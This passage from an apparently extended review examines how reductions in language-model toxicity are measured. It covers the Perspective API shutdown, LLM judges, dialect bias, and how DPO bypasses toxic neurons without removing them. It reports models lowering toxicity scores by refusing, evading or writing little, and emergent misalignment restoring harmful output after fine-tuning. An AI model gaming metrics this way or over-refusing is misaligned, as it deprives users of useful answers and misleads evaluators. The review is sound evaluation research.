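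Results may not be comparable even when studies use the same version of a classifier. HELM used Perspective API's score for the first passage the service picked out, whereas most studies use its score for the whole text.

### Perspective API's closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026, and it offers no help with moving to another tool. It says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. The date was unchanged in late July 2026, and there has been no sign of an extension since.

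Researchers were still publishing new results with the service this year. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite its own toxic sentences, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. On prompts from ToxiGen, the share of outputs scoring above 0.5 on Perspective API fell from 39.5% to 20.0%. The closure doesn't undermine that comparison, as long as the same version of the API scored both models. But from January 2027 nobody will be able to score a competing method's completions with the API, so later work won't be able to use the 20.0% as a baseline.

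Anyone partway through a project should score both models before the service closes and keep the completions so that another classifier can score them later, which isn't possible if only the average was saved.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5,897,618 of about 6.16 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive identifies each record but doesn't include its text, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

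Developers of a new classifier can run it on the archive's datasets and see where its scores differ from Perspective API's. But the archive can't be used to score new completions, because it contains only the classifier's scores and not the classifier. It is also a single late snapshot, so it doesn't show how earlier versions would have scored the same text. Someone could train a model to imitate the archived scores, but that model would reproduce Perspective API's mistakes and might not match its scores on text unlike the datasets, such as a chatbot's refusal.

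The archive accompanies their review of 241 papers. Besides the evaluation and filtering studies mentioned earlier, 83 tested Perspective API as a classifier and 50 used it to study online discussion. Only 18 critiqued the service itself. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should build and govern their own replacement, and set out ten requirements for it. The two that matter most for before-and-after tests are a fixed version that others can cite and a clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid. They also want the tool to accept context, such as who is speaking and who is the target, and want its accuracy published for each language. Finally, they want several funders, so that no single one can end the tool by leaving.

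Their proposal has no budget, and they haven't tested a system against the requirements. They acknowledge that using context would mean collecting more personal data about speakers and targets. They also say that no available classifier has both a fixed version and an adequately stated definition. This last claim seems a little too strong for narrow tools such as LFTW R4 Target, which has downloadable weights and a published definition of hate. But LFTW R4 Target can't replace Perspective API for ordinary insults.

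### What could replace it?

| Replacement | Can researchers fix the version? | Who sets the definition? | Cost | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight classifiers, such as Detoxify | Yes, by keeping a copy of the weights | The people who wrote the labelling instructions | Free to download and cheap to run | Detoxify flags swearing whatever the intent, and its developers warn of bias against minority groups |
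| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No, OpenAI can change the model behind its "latest" label | OpenAI, in 13 fixed categories | Free | Outsiders can't inspect the model or hold it constant |
| Guard models, such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma | Yes, but they must fix the written policy too | Whoever writes the policy | Free to download, but slower to run | Two guard models can give very different toxicity rates |
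| Large language models as judges | Only if the weights are public | Whoever writes the instructions | Often under a cent per text | Agreement with people varies by judge, topic and wording |

An open-weight classifier seems the best main scorer for most before-and-after tests, because other researchers can run the same one years later. OpenAI's endpoint is the closest to Perspective API in convenience, but it brings the same dependence on one company. A researcher testing an OpenAI model also can't rule out that OpenAI used a similar classifier to train the model.

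Fixing the version also has a drawback, because language changes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent insults such as "cogsucker", for people attached to chatbots. A classifier trained in 2021 is unlikely to have learned them. To cover new slang, a researcher can add a newer scorer and report both results, which preserves the old comparison.

A replacement classifier can also change what counts as toxic. *ToxiFrench* (2025) presents a French model that targets "actionable harm" instead of offensive language. The paper shows cases where the model contradicts the labels in RTP-LX, the multilingual prompt set, because the text is vulgar but attacks nobody. If a study scored its base model with Perspective API and its aligned model with a classifier like this, harmless swearing would disappear from the results even if the aligned model swore as much as the base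 model.

### How well do language models agree with people?

When a large language model acts as a judge, the researcher gives it a definition of toxicity and a text and asks for a label or score. Studies usually report its agreement with people as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one assigns each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

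*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested eight language models as toxicity judges against human labels on 766 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI. Each model received Perspective API's definition of toxicity and rules for borderline cases. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, with GPT-5.4-mini the highest. The top score is good, since three experienced annotators reached 0.69 among themselves on the more heated half of the sample before they discussed their differences. The comparison is rough because the annotators' figure is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The study also ran each model only once, and only 112 of the posts were toxic.

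The same test shows how a provider's upgrade to a judge can change the results. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were toxic. GPT-5.4-mini caught 79%, and 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic. GPT-5-mini must therefore have flagged about 29% of all posts, and GPT-5.4-mini about 16%. A study that used GPT-5-mini for its first measurement and GPT-5.4-mini for its second could report a 45% fall in toxicity on identical text.

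The kappa of 0.72 may not hold for a language model's completions, partly because toxicity is usually much rarer in them. About 15% of the Reddit posts were toxic. If GPT-5.4-mini made errors at the same rates on completions of which 1% were toxic, its kappa would be about 0.22. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested whether models follow written rules for their behaviour, reports low kappas for the same reason, since most responses complied. It therefore compares the judges' kappas with those between people, and on average the judges did as well or better.

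The texts also differ. A chat model might quote an insult to explain why it won't continue a prompt, which people rarely do in Reddit posts. The rules for borderline cases also covered criticism of AI companies, which has little to do with most toxicity prompts.

Some studies have compared LLM judges with people on model responses, though for qualities other than toxicity. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers undesirable behaviour in AI responses, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 with human annotators, close to the 0.76 between people. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.60. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote, at 0.74, was no better than the best judge alone. The majority vote's kappa ranged from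 0.34 to 0.97 across individual criteria, so a good overall figure can hide poor agreement on some of them.

Judges can also disagree badly with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three models identical instructions for labelling medical answers, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.118. Researchers who used only one of the models would not have seen this disagreement.

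Agreement tends to be lowest on the hardest cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and the judges did best where those people agreed. So a judge may become less accurate if training removes blatant abuse and leaves mostly borderline remarks.

Agreement may also depend on which model wrote the text. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people scored 100 responses from six models on a five-point scale. Their scores matched on 56% of all responses but on only 18% of GPT-4o's (two out of 11). This is weak evidence because the GPT-4o sample is so small.

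### Own-family bias and the wording of the instructions

A model used as a judge may be lenient towards text from its own model family, perhaps because the style is familiar. The small 2026 evaluation by Srikantha and colleagues ran this risk. They rejected Perspective API partly because it could change or go offline, and chose Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the judge. They ruled out the three open models they were testing because a model shouldn't judge its own output, but they were also testing Claude Haiku, which ranked first.

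The result isn't evidence of favouritism. Any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" automatically got 0.05 without going to the judge. Claude Haiku's average was exactly 0.050, so the judge probably graded none of its responses. The lowest-ranked model averaged 0.085. Over 30 prompts, a single response scoring 1.0 instead of 0.05 would explain almost the whole gap. A worse flaw in the automatic rule is that it would also give 0.05 to a reply containing an insult followed by "I'm sorry".

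Testing for own-family bias requires judges from at least two families. Suppose Judge A flags 2% of Model A's completions and 4% of Model B's, while Judge B flags 3% of each. At least one judge is treating the two models differently from how people would, and human labels can show which. Own-family bias can also affect before-and-after tests, which compare two versions of one model. If the developer used a model from the judge's family to supply the preferences, training may have made the aligned version write more like the judge, and any leniency would then lower only the aligned version's score.

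The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the scores. Srikantha and colleagues' judge prompt doesn't define toxicity and only describes three points on a scale. In their description, a score of 1.0 means "extremely toxic or harmful", but in their code it means "extremely toxic or hateful". Polite instructions for making a poison are harmful but not hateful, so they could receive very different scores under the two versions. Publishing the exact wording is therefore essential. Scoring the same completions with several reasonable wordings would also show whether the measured reduction depends on a particular one.

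The judge's training can matter even more than its instructions. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* compared language models as detectors of toxic ToxiGen statements. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless statements, while the instruction-tuned version wrongly flagged 1%, and both caught every toxic statement. The tuned model's near-perfect result may overstate its accuracy, because ToxiGen has been public since 2022 and could have been in its training data.

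### Two scorers instead of one

Some 2026 work uses two scorers to check whether a result depends on the choice of scorer. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* tested ways of making a model less toxic by editing its weights rather than by preference training, but the measurement is the same. The paper used Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, to score each model before and after editing. The table gives the share of responses that each guard model marked unsafe, along with perplexity as a check on fluency.

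| Edited model | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 30 → 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22 → 25 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18 → 36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, strongest edit | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22 → 9,297 |

The two scorers give very different figures for how much of the text is unsafe. Their figures for the change in TinyLlama are closer, with a relative fall of about a third on both. For Llama 3.2 the falls are 55% and 15%, and Qwen improved only on PolyGuard. When the researchers edited the attention layers instead, toxicity sometimes rose on one scorer and fell on the other.

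Some of these differences may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 responses per measurement. If so, the paper's "complete" elimination of unsafe text from Gemma, as measured by Llama Guard, is a drop from two unsafe responses to zero.

According to the paper, PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers, while Llama Guard checks only for harmful content. This difference would greatly affect the scores of aligned models, which refuse more often. But the study had no human labels, so this explanation is untested, and the results can't show which scorer was closer to people's judgement.

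The last row shows a mistake that can't be detected with a second toxicity scorer. Both scorers classified zero responses as unsafe, but the edit had destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text.

Two scorers are most useful when they don't share training data or labels. Detoxify would be a poor check on Perspective API, since both were trained on Jigsaw's labels. Researchers should also choose the main scorer before seeing the results, or they could report whichever shows the larger fall in toxicity. If the two scorers lead to different conclusions about whether training helped, people should label a sample of the completions they score differently, taken from both the base and the aligned model.

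## What can a lower toxicity score fail to show?

If people agree with a toxicity score, nobody trained the model to lower it, and the classifier stayed the same throughout, then a lower score means that the model's completions contain less toxic language. The completions may still be less useful than before, and the model may still be able to write abuse.

### Cheap ways to score low

A model can lower its toxicity score without getting better at writing polite text. It can refuse, change the subject, produce text that makes no sense, or write very little, since an empty completion is never toxic. Each of these behaviors needs its own check.

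| Way to score low | Measure that catches it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Refusal rate, on harmless prompts as well as toxic ones | Evasive answers that contain no stock phrase |
| Writing little | Average length | Padding |
| Changing the subject | Human ratings of relevance, or accuracy on a task with known answers | Drift on prompts in a dialect the raters don't know |
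| Losing fluency | Perplexity, or human preference between the old and new completions | Damage to one dialect, if all the test text is in another |

Human preference is the broadest of these checks. It exposed the SFT version of InstructGPT, which people rated the least toxic but liked least.

Researchers calculate perplexity on two kinds of text. Li and colleagues measured how predictable each model's own completions were. The more common fluency check measures how well a model predicts each token of a fixed text written by people. A chat model that refused every request could pass this check, because the model doesn't have to generate a reply.

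The checks can also give conflicting results. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and F1, which here means how much a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence overlaps with the real continuation. The table shows perplexity itself, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

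| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 21.8 → 23.3 | 0.193 → 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 7.0 → 14.7 | 0.225 → 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 100 → 172 | 0.231 → 0.228 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 5.8 → 7.5 | 0.221 → 0.223 |

Toxicity fell by half or more in every model, and F1 hardly changed. But Llama's perplexity doubled, which is easy to overlook because the paper reports the logarithm of perplexity, which rose from 1.94 to 2.69. Llama may have become noticeably worse at writing, or just worse at predicting the text of encyclopaedia articles. Asking people to compare its completions from before and after training would help show which.

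A simple way to combine the checks is to count the responses that are both non-toxic and on task. Suppose the share of a model's responses that are toxic falls from 10% before training to 1% after, but the share that are both non-toxic and on task also falls, from 72% to 60%. The toxicity rate has dropped by 90%, but fewer people get an answer they can use.

### Worse text for some dialects and groups

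An average over all prompts can hide a loss of quality that falls mainly on certain people. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for this in GPT-2 Medium. They tried four ways of making it less toxic:

- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, the steering method described earlier
- GeDi, which adjusts the model's token probabilities using a second, smaller language model
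- generating ten completions and keeping the one a classifier scored lowest

None of these is preference training, but all four relied on the Civil Comments labels, which researchers have also used to train toxicity reward models.

The test text came from a collection of tweets in African-American English, each paired with an equivalent in standard American English. Xu and colleagues also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They then measured how much harder each kind of text became for the model to predict. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in standard English and 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities.

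Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on standard English. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. That setting is extreme, but GeDi's default was so strong that perplexity became nearly infinite, and the researchers had to use a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

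The researchers also had people judge the models' writing. They cut tweets in half to make 50 prompts in each dialect and had the models write 30 more tokens. Crowdworkers then compared each completion with one from plain GPT-2. They found the detoxified models less toxic, but usually also less fluent and less relevant, and the loss was greater on prompts in African-American English. One prompt describes confronting a man who is disrespecting a woman, and breaks off after the writer mentions being a virgin. The PPLM model continued the confrontation when given the standard English version, but wrote about a virgin "in heaven" when given the African-American English version. A toxicity classifier would probably rate both completions as non-toxic.

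Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, so the dialect is overrepresented among the comments labelled toxic. Identity words are overrepresented there too. Each method then steers the model away from the dialect and identity words as well as from abuse. This builds the classifier bias discussed earlier into the language model, and people who write in their own dialect may have to switch to standard English to get a good answer. The paper also cites Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

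Some of the measured damage arose because the training data were news comments and the test data were tweets, so the models got worse on standard English tweets as well. This mismatch and the small sample of fifty prompts per dialect make the size of the extra loss uncertain, though the perplexity results and the human ratings agree on its direction.

It is less clear whether preference training causes the same loss. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured perplexity for ten open-weight models, some base and some instruction-tuned, on tweets from the same collection. Perplexity averaged 243 on African-American English and 71 on standard English. This ratio of 3.4 is close to GPT-2's before detoxification, so the gap has persisted across several generations of models. But Abdullah and Orji averaged over all ten models and didn't compare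 versions of one model before and after preference training, so their figures can't show whether that training widened the gap.

Preference training may disadvantage speakers of some varieties of English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models tended to disfavour text in African-American English and were about 4% less accurate on it. Training with such a reward model would push a language model towards standard English. Abdullah and Orji also describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models mostly replied in standard American English whatever the input, and speakers of the less privileged varieties rated the replies they got as more stereotyping and condescending. GPT-4 understood the varieties better than GPT-3.5 did, but its replies were more stereotyping. A toxicity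 score could easily miss this kind of harm, because a condescending reply can be polite.

Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could calculate the perplexity of an SFT checkpoint and its PPO or DPO version on the same paired tweets, then have speakers of each dialect rate the two models' replies.

### Stereotypes that never reach the output

A model can also treat people differently without writing anything offensive about them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 models for this with a method they call matched guise probing. They adapted it from a 1960s experiment in which listeners judged speakers from recordings in different languages or dialects.

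The researchers put a text into a prompt that asks what its author is like, then read off the probability the model gives to various adjectives. They do this twice, once for each dialect. In one pair, the African-American English text begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and the standard English one begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompt never mentions race. The association between an adjective *t* and the dialect is the average log ratio over *n* pairs of texts:

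$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t \mid \text{African-American English text } i)}{p(t \mid \text{standard English text } i)}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.0012 after the first text and 0.0010 after the second, that pair contributes log 1.2, or 0.18. Hofmann and colleagues call these associations covert. They measure overt associations by naming the person's race in the prompt instead.

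For GPT-4, the adjectives with the strongest overt association with African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The strongest covert ones were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The associations also affected decisions. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, the *Nature* version of the study, describes hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. Across the models tested, the conviction rate was 68.7% for statements in African-American English and 62.1% for those in standard English. The word "convicted" isn't toxic, so no toxicity classifier would flag it.

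The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback changes. They rated each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average overt rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the average covert rating went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without reducing it.

The evidence that human feedback failed to reduce covert stereotypes is weaker than the headline suggests. The comparison used nine prompts per model, and a rough 95% interval for the change in covert stereotypes runs from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.6. The stereotypes could therefore have softened quite a lot while remaining negative. GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback.

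In the more controlled experiment, *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods. They used Anthropic's dataset, the same data on which Li and colleagues found no net change in toxicity. The overall pattern of covert associations barely changed with any method, while overt associations changed more. Training for three epochs or translating about 75,000 of the preference examples into African-American English didn't change the covert pattern much either.

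This supports the main finding, with some complications. Llama 3 also associated very favourable adjectives more strongly with African-American English than neutral ones, so its covert pattern was not simply negative. Its overt associations were unfavourable, unlike those of most models Hofmann and colleagues tested. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more training, associated nearly all the adjectives, good and bad, more with standard English. Heavier training can evidently change covert associations, but it didn't make the model treat the two dialects equally.

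Tests on newer models still find covert bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate paired tweets on 12 traits. When rating each tweet separately, all three models scored the standard English versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both tweets together, as they might when ranking job applicants. The average effect for DeepSeek-V3 was about 52% larger.

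Naming the dialect often widened these side-by-side gaps further. This result may be compatible with the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, although Kondapally and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Hofmann and colleagues named a person's race and supplied no dialect text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues gave the model text in dialect and labelled it as such. Developers may have trained models to describe racial groups favourably without affecting how the models rate text labelled as dialect.

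Abdullah and Orji found smaller effects in their ten models. Negative adjectives about a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate were about 17% more probable after African-American English than after standard English. That is only modestly more than the variation from swapping trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Some opposites also became more probable together, such as "dirty" and "clean" for roommates who wrote in African-American English. Part of the measured bias may therefore come from the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text rather than a stereotype. Still, all ten models favoured negative adjectives for roommates who wrote in the dialect.

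Stereotypes can also become more visible while toxicity stays level, as they did in the models that Li and colleagues trained. A claim that training made a model fairer therefore needs a separate test of fairness.

### What DPO changes inside a model

A lower score also does not show whether the model has lost the ability to write abuse or has only stopped using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues investigated this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) by examining the internals of GPT-2 Medium.

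Each of the model's 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 units called neurons. A neuron has a key vector **k**, which determines what activates it, and a value vector **v**, which it adds to the model's internal representation of the text. For a representation **x**, the block's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where σ is a function that keeps the activation close to zero unless **x** and **k** point in similar directions. Every value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

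Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate toxic from non-toxic comments using only the model's final-layer representations, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe's weights define a direction associated with toxicity. To find the value vectors that promote toxic language, they picked the 128 that pointed most nearly in that direction. The top ones mostly promoted swearwords, insults and sexual terms. As a check, the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the representation while the model was generating text, and average toxicity on the "challenging" prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245.

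Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, with only a small rise in perplexity. Yet the weights hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors stayed practically the same, but the model activated them less strongly. Many small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the representation, which now tended to miss the regions that activate the toxic neurons.

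Lee and colleagues describe the ability to write toxic text as bypassed, not removed. Their most direct evidence is that making a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate, without any retraining, returned average toxicity to its original level and left perplexity unchanged. The trained model therefore still contained what it needed to write toxic text. The result is weaker evidence that they had reversed exactly what DPO did, since boosting those neurons might raise toxicity in any model that has them.

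The result makes sense because DPO's objective penalises drifting from the starting model. Lee and colleagues suggest that this penalty favours small changes spread over many weights. Removing the ability to produce toxic text altogether would probably take larger changes, and the objective doesn't require its removal.

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later disputed part of this account. In each of their four original models, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If lower activations in these neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced about 24% in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

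The rest of the effect was spread over the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, leaving a net reduction. Some of the reduction came from neurons whose value vectors point away from toxicity and which became more active. Copying the activations of all the neurons that contributed less to the toxic direction lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the researchers chose these neurons for having reduced their contribution.

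Both papers report that DPO leaves the value vectors nearly unchanged, so the claim that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text still looks sound, but the simpler idea that a developer could find and delete a few toxic neurons seems wrong. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* also found that the location of toxicity differs between models, with the strongest signs in early layers of TinyLlama and in late layers of Llama 3.2 3B. A fix designed for one model may therefore do little for another.

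### Later fine-tuning can undo the reduction

If preference training leaves a model able to produce toxic text, further training may bring that behavior back, even when the new data contain no abuse. In one version of this, called emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) started with three sizes of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already aligned. They fine-tuned some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or harmful advice. Afterward, they trained the same copies on correct answers or secure code to see whether this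 would reverse the damage. Scores range from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful) and are averaged over the three sizes.

| Fine-tuning data | Released model | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The largest model recovered best from the trivia, going from 0.80 back to 0.18. The smallest didn't improve after training on secure code.

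These figures overstate how often an ordinary reply would be harmful, because the researchers drew ten responses per prompt and kept only the worst. If each response were either harmless or fully harmful, with the same independent chance of being harmful, a score of 0.71 would correspond to a chance of only about 12%, and the released models' 0.07 to about 0.7%. The rise would still be more than tenfold. The judge was GPT-4.1 itself and scored harm in general, including dangerous advice, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase was toxic language.

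A toxicity score applies to one checkpoint. If a company fine-tunes an aligned model on its own customer records, the developer's published score no longer applies to the resulting model, and the company needs to run the test again. A new test is also needed when the developer updates the model.

The score also depends on the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a model gives toxic replies to 0.1% of ordinary requests and 30% of deliberate provocations. If 1% of its users' requests are provocations, about 0.4% of all its replies will be toxic. If 10% are provocations, the same model will give toxic replies about 3.1% of the time. The score depends on the model's instructions as well. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 was far less toxic than GPT-3 until the researchers told it to be offensive.

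### The case for caring about ordinary behaviour

Most people who use a chat service use the model as the developer deployed it, and never fine-tune it or edit its neurons. If a service sends ten million replies a day and training cuts the toxic share from 1% to 0.1%, its users see 90,000 fewer toxic replies a day. A researcher with access to the weights could make the model toxic again, but that doesn't affect these users.

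Removing the ability completely might not be desirable. A model that helps moderators has to recognise slurs and threats, and one that translates a novel may have to write them. Xu and colleagues found that cruder methods made the model worse at reading harmless text that resembled what annotators had called toxic. For a hosted service, it could be better to change what a model usually does and leave most of its knowledge of language alone.

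The argument is much weaker for models with downloadable weights. Anyone can fine-tune these models, and Lee and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 examples undid a model's alignment. Developers of open models should therefore report toxicity after further fine-tuning as well as at release.

Even for a hosted service, some users' experiences differ from the average. After training, speakers of African-American English may get fewer insults but vaguer or more condescending answers. To find out, the developer would have to measure toxicity and answer quality separately for each dialect, and have speakers of that dialect judge the quality.
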